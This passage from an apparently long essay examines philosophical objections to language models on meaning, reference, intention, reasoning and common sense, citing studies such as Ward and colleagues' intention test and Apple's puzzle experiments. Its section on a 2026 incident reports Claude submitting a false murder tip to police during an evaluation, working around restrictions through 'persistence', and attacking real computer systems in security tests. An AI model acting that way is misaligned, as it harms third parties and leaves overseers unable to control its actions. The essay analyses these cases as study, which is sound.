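The first premise holds for a model trained on text alone, and Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to such systems. Many current models were also trained on images, or on tasks in which software checks the result. The argument as it stands does not apply to these models, although someone might doubt that images and checks connect them to the world enough.

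Some philosophers would reject the second premise because they think meaning depends on how words and concepts relate to one another. For example, part of knowing what "bachelor" means is knowing that it rules out "married", which a model could learn from text.

The third premise is open to question because the two kinds of thing may not be independent. People write about cities partly because of where the cities are, so text contains traces of geography. This would explain how Llama-2 learned to encode the locations of places from text alone. A defender of the premise can reply that someone might reconstruct a map of every city without knowing which real city any dot stands for.

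The bear makes the argument more vivid but is not one of its premises. The octopus fails because A and B had never discussed anything similar, whereas language models have trained on a lot of text about bears and sticks. Excellent advice from a model would not refute any of the four steps, because they are about what training can teach, not which questions a model will get wrong. A critic who relies on the bear is making a task denial, which anyone can check by asking a model how to fend off a bear.

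### Words that refer through their history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) replies to a closely related argument, that words produced by a system with access only to form cannot refer to anything. It compares two occurrences of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants happen to trace the first in the sand, and a logic student called Luke texts the second. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

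Luke's only source is a one-sentence article that makes the same mistake. He has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke plainly said something false about Peano, but if a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, he would have said something true about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the name refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

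This approach, called externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them calls an elm a beech, they have made a mistake, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. He also imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water" but would have been talking about different liquids.

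The words in a language model's training text also have a history of this kind. The name "Peano" in that text goes back to Peano, whether or not the model can find this out. If the model belongs to the community that uses the name, its word refers to him, even though it has never had contact with him. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that models belong to the community. They say that the way models converse makes them look more like Luke than like the ants, and that the question is whether models are members of the community, not whether they have experienced the world.

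They end with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and can communicate only through text on a screen. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to chat about Peano, most people would accept that he was talking about Peano. But Izzy has a human brain, and his similarities to a model will not persuade someone who thinks that models lack something he has.

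The reply is a weaker objection to Bender and Koller than it may seem, because it addresses a different question. As Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge, Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn what words mean, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words refer. Luke's word refers to Peano although Luke has learned almost nothing about him. Similarly, the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts even if the octopus could not recognise one. Someone could therefore accept both arguments and say that a model trained only on text produces meaningful words without knowing what they mean.

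### Whether words need a speaker who means them

One objection to Mandelkern and Linzen is that what words are about depends on the speaker's intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only if a speaker intends one, and that language models have no such intentions.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, a speaker called Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket or baseball bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes that's what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determined what she said, rather than the circumstances or her listeners' interpretation.

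They extend the point to words that are not ambiguous in this way. "There is something in the boot" is about a shoe in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, so its meaning depends on which English the speaker chooses to speak. A causal history does not settle which English that is, because both uses of "boot" have one.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some intention might be necessary for reference, but they think a very minimal one would be enough. Luke only has to intend, perhaps without ever thinking about it, to use "Peano" as his community does; he need not intend to refer to someone who fits his beliefs. Children do this long before they can explain it, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against requiring more of a model than of a child. They leave open whether models can have even this minimal intention.

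Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people sometimes defer in this way. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind the speaker meant, her words mean whatever the speaker meant. But they think such cases are rare for ambiguous words, and a model that writes a new sentence about a bat is not repeating anyone's remark.

Researchers could test part of this. Suppose a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window. They could ask the model whether the bat might bite, or check whether the network's activity before the word "bat" appears differs depending on whether the bat is an animal or a club. If there were such a difference, and changing it altered what the model went on to write, the model would have a state that served some of the same functions as Sita's intention. Whether that state is an intention depends on what else an intention requires.

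### Intention as a state and as a description

When we say that Alice went to the kitchen because she intended to make tea, we usually mean that her intention is a state in her that helped cause her to go there and will keep guiding what she does. If the kettle is broken, she will probably try a saucepan. If someone hands her a cup of tea on the way, she may turn back.

"Intends" can also be a useful summary of behaviour. A gardener may say that a vine is trying to reach the light, and expect it to grow towards the window, without supposing that the vine contains a plan. The summary is good if the vine still grows towards the light after somebody moves the pot.

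Behaviour can show how well talk of goals predicts what a model does. To show that an internal state produces the behaviour, researchers would need to find something in the system that represents the goal, and then show that altering it changes the behaviour. Anyone who denies that a model has intentions should make clear whether they mean that talk of goals does not help to predict the model or that nothing inside the model represents a goal, because the two claims call for different evidence.

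### Would the agent still act if the outcome were guaranteed?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can be tested. Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. She wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. In general, an agent who chose action *a* intended an outcome if some other action *a′* would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed under *a′*.

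Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 to Bob, the trouble of starting a fire is worth −2, and he doesn't care about the car. His payoff from the fire is then 8. The table shows what happens if various outcomes are guaranteed whether or not he starts the fire.

| Guaranteed in any case | Payoff with the fire | Payoff without it | Did Bob intend this outcome? |
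|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | – |
| The insurance money | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| The destruction of Alice's car | 8 | 0 | No |

Bob would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, but not if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So he acted to get the money, and the car's destruction was a side effect, even if he knew it would happen.

People can act for more than one reason. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 3 to him, so the fire is now worth 11. Doing nothing is worth 10 if only the money is guaranteed and 3 if only the car's destruction is, so he would still set the fire in either case. If both are guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 13 and he would not set it. Under the full definition, a set of outcomes is intended if guaranteeing all of them would be enough to change the decision and guaranteeing any smaller set of them would not,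 so Bob intended both the money and the car's destruction.

The full definition also excludes outcomes that occur by luck. Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends videos and gets a payoff of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. If it shows something addictive to keep the user watching, it intends the user to watch. If the user falls asleep with the app running, the program also gets its payoff, but it did not intend that outcome, because nothing it chose could have made a difference.

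An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. In one example, Louis plans to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the definition to the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect.

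Researchers usually can't see that picture, so there is also a behavioural version. They guarantee the outcome in advance and watch whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an ideal agent that always chooses the best action, however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems are not like this. The behavioural version also counts very simple systems as having intentions. If somebody lights a fire in a room, the thermostat turns off the heating, so by this test it had intended to warm the room. Passing the test therefore supports describing a system as having intentions, but does not by itself show that it has a state like Alice's plan to make tea.

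### What the test found in a game player and in GPT-4

Ward and colleagues apply the test to programs that play the video game CoinRun, in which the player has to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had trained one program on such levels and then moved the coin. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, the program still went to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that collecting the coin had not been its reason for going there, although anyone watching it on ordinary levels would have thought so. Another program, trained with the coin in varied places, did change its route, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

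They then tried the test on GPT-4. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it advised him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. By the definition, this change in advice is evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek medical help.

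In another conversation, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it stopped hinting, but if the user had mentioned an apple, it continued. The apple is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 didn't stop just because the user had named a fruit. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first aimed for "monkey" as a means to "banana", then moved on to "banana" itself.

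These are demonstrations on an old model, and they don't measure how often it behaves this way. The aspirin example also lacks a control like the apple. If GPT-4 had given the same advice after the user added that a plumber was on the way, the advice would not have depended on the ambulance.

The test went wrong in one example. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped once he claimed to know how.

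Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A further test could have the user name C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name was enough to cause the refusal, regardless of what the user knew.

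### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The same questions arose about a real incident. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a website of the Philadelphia police. It was working on an automated evaluation in which, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, and they then found that it had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

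The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page did not describe the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) also reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

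The tip was about a particular murder, at least if a model's words can refer at all. It was also false. Neither fact shows that the model intended to mislead anyone. A person who intends to mislead the police with a statement normally takes it to be false, expects them to believe it, and makes it for that reason. There are at least three other readings of what the model did:

- It was trying to complete an example task, and a false statement to the police was a side effect.
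- It did not take the form to have a real reader, so it had no one in mind to mislead.
- It produced the kind of text that people usually write in such a box, without any aim that would help to explain it.

The known facts fit the first of these better than an attempt to mislead. The model had to find something to do on the page, and it would not have helped with its reported task if the police had believed the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted as one of several kinds of unintended action. Fortune quotes the company's explanation that most of the actions were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation describes a pattern in Claude's behaviour but does not establish what Claude was aiming at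 in this case, particularly as the instructions had not ruled out forms.

Models under evaluation may have false beliefs about their situation. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told in the evaluation prompt that everything was a simulation without internet access, and the company said it had acted under a "false belief". If so, Claude, like Louis, did not intend what it did under the description "attacking real computer systems". Excusing the police tip in the same way would require evidence that Claude thought the police form was part of an exercise.

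Researchers could compare the readings by running the model many times on a private copy of the website, changing one fact at a time. The predictions below assume that the model notices the change and believes it.

| Change to the set-up | If it aims to mislead the police | If it aims to complete a task | If it only continues familiar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page says the police already have this sighting and believe it | Stops, or invents something else | Still submits | Probably still submits |
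| The page says nobody will read the form | Stops | Still submits | Probably still submits |
| A harmless form on the page would also count as a task | Still prefers the police form | Accepts either form | Depends on the wording of the forms |
| The record shows that the task is already complete | May still submit | Stops | Probably still submits |

Each change would need a control, like the apple in the banana game. If adding an irrelevant sentence to the page also made the model stop, the content of the relevant sentence would not explain why it stopped. The rows about readers are also relevant to the false belief. If the model submits the tip when the page says nobody will read it but stops when the page stresses that a detective will, it probably did not take a real reader into account the first time.

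To establish that the model lied, researchers would also have to show that it took the statement to be false when it wrote it. Asking it afterwards whether it had ever been to Philadelphia would not be enough, because a model can have information and fail to use it, as GPT-4o's faulty rhyme showed. Researchers would have better evidence if they found that the model represented the statement as false while writing, and that suppressing this representation changed the tip.

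Even with all these results, "intended to mislead" could mean two things. Lawyers sometimes count the almost certain side effects of an action as indirectly intended, whereas Ward and colleagues count only outcomes that give the agent a reason to act. If the model had foreseen that a detective would believe the tip, but submitted it only to finish its task, it would have intended to mislead in the lawyers' sense but not in Ward and colleagues' sense. The difference would have mattered little to the detective, who might have spent a day looking for a witness who didn't exist.

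## Reasoning

Anyone who intends to do something usually has to reason about how to do it. Critics often say that language models cannot reason, which may be a denial of any of three abilities:

- Drawing valid conclusions, meaning conclusions that must be true if the premises are. If every disc is on the third peg, and this is one of the discs, then it is on the third peg.
- Following a procedure of many steps, such as long division, without going wrong.
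- Solving problems unlike any the solver has seen before.

A pocket calculator divides reliably but can't solve an unfamiliar puzzle, and a detective who solves unfamiliar cases may still make mistakes in long division. So a system's lack of one of these abilities is weak evidence that it lacks the other.

### Whether pattern matching excludes reasoning

Some reasoning is pattern matching, though people often deny that AI reasons by saying "that's pattern matching, not reasoning". Logicians define one basic rule by a pattern, in which "Q" follows from "if P, then Q" and "P". Anyone who spots this pattern in "if it's Tuesday, the museum is shut" and "it's Tuesday" can conclude that the museum is shut, even if they know nothing about museums. Mathematicians also solve new problems by noticing a resemblance to old ones.

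Pattern matching and reasoning exclude each other only when the pattern consists of features that are irrelevant to the answer, as when BERT relied on words such as "not". If the claim that a system doesn't reason means that it relies on such features, then changing an irrelevant detail of a problem should affect how often the system gets it right.

Critics who think that reasoning also requires a particular internal process, such as applying explicit rules, need evidence about what happens inside the system.

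### Changing only the numbers

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction with a family puzzle called the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. If she has four brothers and one sister, each brother has two sisters.

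The researchers wrote four variations that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven, and gave each one to every model at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one variation and almost never on another. The differences persisted when the researchers told it to think carefully. Someone who had tried only one variation could have concluded that GPT-4 could solve the puzzle easily or that it could not solve it at all.

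The models did not have this trouble with control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition, so the difficulty was not in the arithmetic or in realising that Alice is a girl. Nezhurina and colleagues concluded that the models failed to recognise the variations as the same problem. A system that had worked out the rule "add one to the number of sisters" should do about equally well with any small numbers, so GPT-4 was probably doing something else, though the results don't show what.

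The study also covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B and several reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. The reasoning models did clearly better on average, but their accuracy still varied strongly with the numbers in the puzzle. The journal version appeared in January 2026, but newer models have since overtaken all of these and would need separate tests. Those tests would need a new puzzle, because training on data from this one raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from zero to a high level on all the variations.

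### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of whether reasoning models were capable of "generalizable reasoning" or relied on forms of pattern matching. They tested the models on four puzzles, varying the size of each without changing its rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
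| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap places along a line | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Row *n* actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

They mainly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with and without extended reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Software checked every move, and a solution failed if it contained a single illegal move.

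The standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Claude nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs but almost never with eight. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

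Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers. They acknowledged that puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning tasks.

The scientist Gary Marcus went further in BLOG@CACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, where he saw the results as support for his argument, made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training examples but tend to break down outside it. He conceded that many people also fail with eight discs. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told him that the argument did not assume that people have no limits. Mirzadeh said that the models failed even when they only had to follow given steps, and that their process was "not logical and intelligent".

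### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and was largely written by Claude Opus. It pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across under these rules. The Apple researchers had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. They removed the puzzles from a revised version of their paper.

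The mistake does not explain the other failures, because most of the models already failed with three pairs. In one published transcript with only two pairs, Claude failed to draw valid conclusions when it rejected several legal positions, overlooked a real violation and declared its five-crossing solution correct.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the models cut their answers short because the lists of moves were too long. Some models wrote that they were stopping "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 discs. But most of the models failed by nine discs, where the solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models were stopping well before they had to. That could explain unfinished lists but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that with ten discs, the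 first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. So they could state the method, though they may have recalled it, since programs for this puzzle are easy to find online. Shojaee and colleagues likened using a program to using software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. That comparison is fair if the test is meant to show whether a model can carry out a long procedure itself, but a correct program is better evidence than a list of 32,767 moves that the model knows the procedure.

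*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently on the Tower of Hanoi from about eight discs. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, it got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes 197 crossings but very little thought, because two pairs can repeatedly row over and one pair can row back, which keeps every actor with their own agent. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle with few solutions. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

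### The arithmetic of a long procedure

To move ten discs, a player has to move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the nine onto it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so ten discs need 1,023 moves.

If a solver knows this method but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping on each move, and never corrects its slips, its chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten discs without error is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. Using the same method, it would succeed about 97% of the time with five discs and almost never with thirteen.

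Small improvements in accuracy per move therefore greatly increase the number of moves a solver can complete without error. At 99% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing about 69 moves. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point about long tasks in general, but adds that language models' accuracy varies from step to step and that they may correct their mistakes.

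This imaginary solver would get past move 690 in half of its attempts, but the models in the Apple study typically made their first mistake with ten discs by about move 100. They therefore made mistakes more often than once in 1,000 moves. Their error rate also wasn't constant, since Claude sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 discs than with ten.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small errors inside the network add up as the text gets longer, until a wrong token becomes the most likely one. They tested three models on eight repetitive tasks. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move and relabelled the discs at random so that the models could not rely on memorised solutions. Accuracy collapsed much as it had in the Apple study.

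In one simple case of the formula, accuracy is 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)), where *c* is the number of steps and *r* is the amount of noise. The table compares this with the accuracy that a constant error rate would give, and *r* is chosen so that the two agree at ten discs.

| Discs | Moves | Constant 99.9% accuracy per move | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 83% |
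| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 11% |

When noise accumulates, a solver can look almost perfect at eight discs and fail most of the time at ten, so an abrupt collapse isn't evidence that the solver has changed its method or given up. The formula fitted most of the results well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked only when the prompt prescribed a method.

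Shojaee and colleagues had considered a related explanation, that the models failed because of unlucky random token choices. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness, and its performance still collapsed at eight discs. This is evidence against that explanation but not against Raju and Netrapalli's, because the errors they describe arise before the software picks a token.

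Both groups found that models failed even when the prompt gave them the method, but they drew opposite conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning is limited, because they could not follow logical steps consistently. Raju and Netrapalli took the failures as evidence that reasoning was not the problem, because the prompt had left nothing to work out. Much of this disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Shojaee and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable if it means following a procedure of many steps, and Raju and Netrapalli's is reasonable if it means finding a solution. The groups could still disagree about what causes the errors.

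### A million moves without a mistake

A failure with ten discs supports only the narrow claim that the model does not reliably write out 1,023 correct moves under those conditions. To test whether it can work out a single move, researchers have to ask for single moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with several models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* and found that the error rate hardly changed as they added discs.

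They then solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which was a small model even then. For each move, their software gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a model is right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, a wrong answer will win the vote about once in a billion moves.

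The voting worked without making the model any better at choosing a move. The claim that GPT-4.1 mini cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs may be true of the model alone but false of the whole system, which also includes the voting software and a strategy that people supplied.

### Chollet's proposal

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems, because its solution is widely known. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill alone can be misleading, since a program may play chess well only because it has practised on millions of games. If two people start with the same knowledge, and one takes ten minutes to reach a standard at a new game that the other takes ten hours to reach, the faster learner has shown more intelligence by Chollet's measure.

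His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC, each with a new rule to work out. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI systems scored below 20% on it until 2024. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, expert panels solved every puzzle, but the average individual solved 60%. The winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

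ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses simple games instead of fixed puzzles. The player isn't told the rules or the aim and has to discover them by trying things out. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a system that needs many more actions to win gets less credit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out, people could solve all the games and the leading AI systems scored under 1%.

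### From under 1% to 100%

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on these games puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks of points and lines. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the difficulty to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and began condensing long histories. With these changes, it completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

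OpenAI's next models did much better. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's two November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| 2026 | System | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

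The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted harness also preserves its reasoning between requests. A person playing under the standard conditions would have to rely on their own notes after forgetting everything else they had thought.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to OpenAI's use of the higher September score. The harness explains the gap between the two scores, because both runs used the same model. But the harness cannot play the games by itself, and the standard score of 62.7% was already far above any score from March. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the higher score is more relevant to a customer who will use the model with its reasoning preserved.

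The denial in March was true of the models of that time with the software that ran them, and the later scores do not change that. But anyone who had applied it to language models in general was wrong by September, whichever software they had in mind.

The high scores are stronger evidence of skill than of learning efficiency. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but the action count leaves out any practice on similar games during training. ARC Prize published a preview of the format in July 2025, so developers had time to prepare for games of this kind, even if the test games were new.

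Marcus was still impressed. ARC Prize had found that Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand, including details such as the length of each moving part. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus accepted that it could build symbolic models of the world "to some unknown extent", which he had long argued AI systems needed to do. He called the robustness of this ability the key question and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the perfect score and users' complaints about failures.

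### What proofs of open problems show

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions. A critic can always suspect that a benchmark's questions resemble something in the training data. That suspicion is weaker when a model proves something mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, because there was no proof for it to memorise.

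The proofs of 2026 refute the claim that AI systems cannot draw valid conclusions. Independent programs checked every step of the Riemann hypothesis proof. But a finished proof leaves out any invalid steps the model may have tried first, so it does not show how often the model's conclusions are valid when nothing checks them.

If one in 1,000 of the proof's 17 million lines had been wrong and left uncorrected, the proof would have had no realistic chance of passing. The checking software stops errors from accumulating, much as voting did in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. The result therefore shows that a model with a checker can complete a very long piece of reasoning, but not that a model could do so without one.

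The proofs count most against the claim that models cannot solve unfamiliar problems. A critic who says the models only recombined known techniques would need to describe a kind of novelty found in mathematicians' proofs but not in the models'. Because Alpöge guided Claude, the Riemann proof is evidence of what the two can do together. OpenAI's October results, most of which took a single prompt, are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

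None of this measures learning efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the models had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Success in mathematics also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, as GPT-5.6 Sol's first scores on simple games showed.

If all of this counts as pattern matching, then pattern matching includes finding proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, and the label gives no reason to expect a model to fail at the next problem.

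## Common sense

A model that solves hard problems may still give advice that almost anyone can see is useless. When it does, critics usually say that it lacks common sense. AI researchers have used this phrase to mean at least three things: knowing what nearly everybody knows, applying that knowledge without being reminded, and noticing which unstated facts matter.

### From McCarthy's airport to the slotted spoon

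In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy described a program he hoped to write, the advice taker. By his definition, a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Given that the car is at home too, that people can walk around a home, and that they can drive around the county once in a car, the program should conclude that the man can walk to his car and then drive to the airport.

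This definition is mainly about applying knowledge. The airport example needs only a few facts, but a program that gave advice about everyday life would need a great many. People rarely write these facts down because everybody knows them. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to supply these facts, and his staff entered millions of facts and rules by hand.

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described another difficulty in 1969, which they called the frame problem. Most things stay the same when somebody acts. A program that reasons by logic may have a rule that walking to a shop puts the walker in the shop, but it can't conclude from this rule that the walker's car is still at home. Somebody would have to add a rule for the car, and more rules for everything else that walking doesn't change. Philosophers later used the same name for the broader problem of telling which of countless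 facts bear on a decision without checking them all.

A system can have one of the three abilities without the others. A database like Cyc's holds a lot of shared knowledge but produces no warning for a traveller unless a program consults it. The advice taker, given only the facts about the airport, would apply them without a reminder but have no information about passports. A visitor who thinks to ask before setting out whether pharmacies abroad need a paper prescription has noticed what matters without having the knowledge.

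Language models sometimes fail to apply knowledge they have. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that invite calculation or planning but depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, pointed out the problem and declined the request in 27.1% of cases. In another 44.0% it recognised the problem but complied anyway, and in 28.6% it did the whole task without mentioning the problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases.

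When Wu and colleagues removed the distracting task and asked about the underlying fact, the models could often state it. But they tested cases in which a model had already recognised the problem and still complied, so the result is weaker evidence about cases in which it didn't notice the problem. The percentages also don't measure how often users would run into such failures, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests to make them harder and selected ones that a strong model had failed.

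### Winograd schemas

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test of common sense that he thought would be harder to fake than the Turing test. He based it on a pair of sentences that Terry Winograd had published in 1972. In a typical example, the first sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the second ends with "too small" instead. The test-taker must say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second.

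Levesque thought such pairs would be hard to solve with tricks, because grammar allows "it" to refer to either noun. A program that always chooses the first noun, or the more common one, gets one sentence right and the other wrong. To get both right, a program seems to need the knowledge that a large object won't fit in a small container.

Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern also set out to exclude pairs that could be solved by counting which words occur together in a huge collection of text. In one of their examples of a bad pair, some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant in one version, and because "they" were carcinogenic in the other. Since "pregnant" can only describe the women and "carcinogenic" only the pills, a program can work out what "they" refers to while ignoring the rest of the sentence.

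The test looked hard for a few years. A 2016 competition offered $25,000 for a score of 90%, and the best entry scored 58%. Two years later, researchers at Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used a language model to calculate which sentence was more probable. If "the trophy is too big" gets a higher probability than "the suitcase is too big", the answer is the trophy. This method answered almost 64% of a standard set of 273 questions correctly. By 2019, models with extra training on similar sentences were scoring above 90%.

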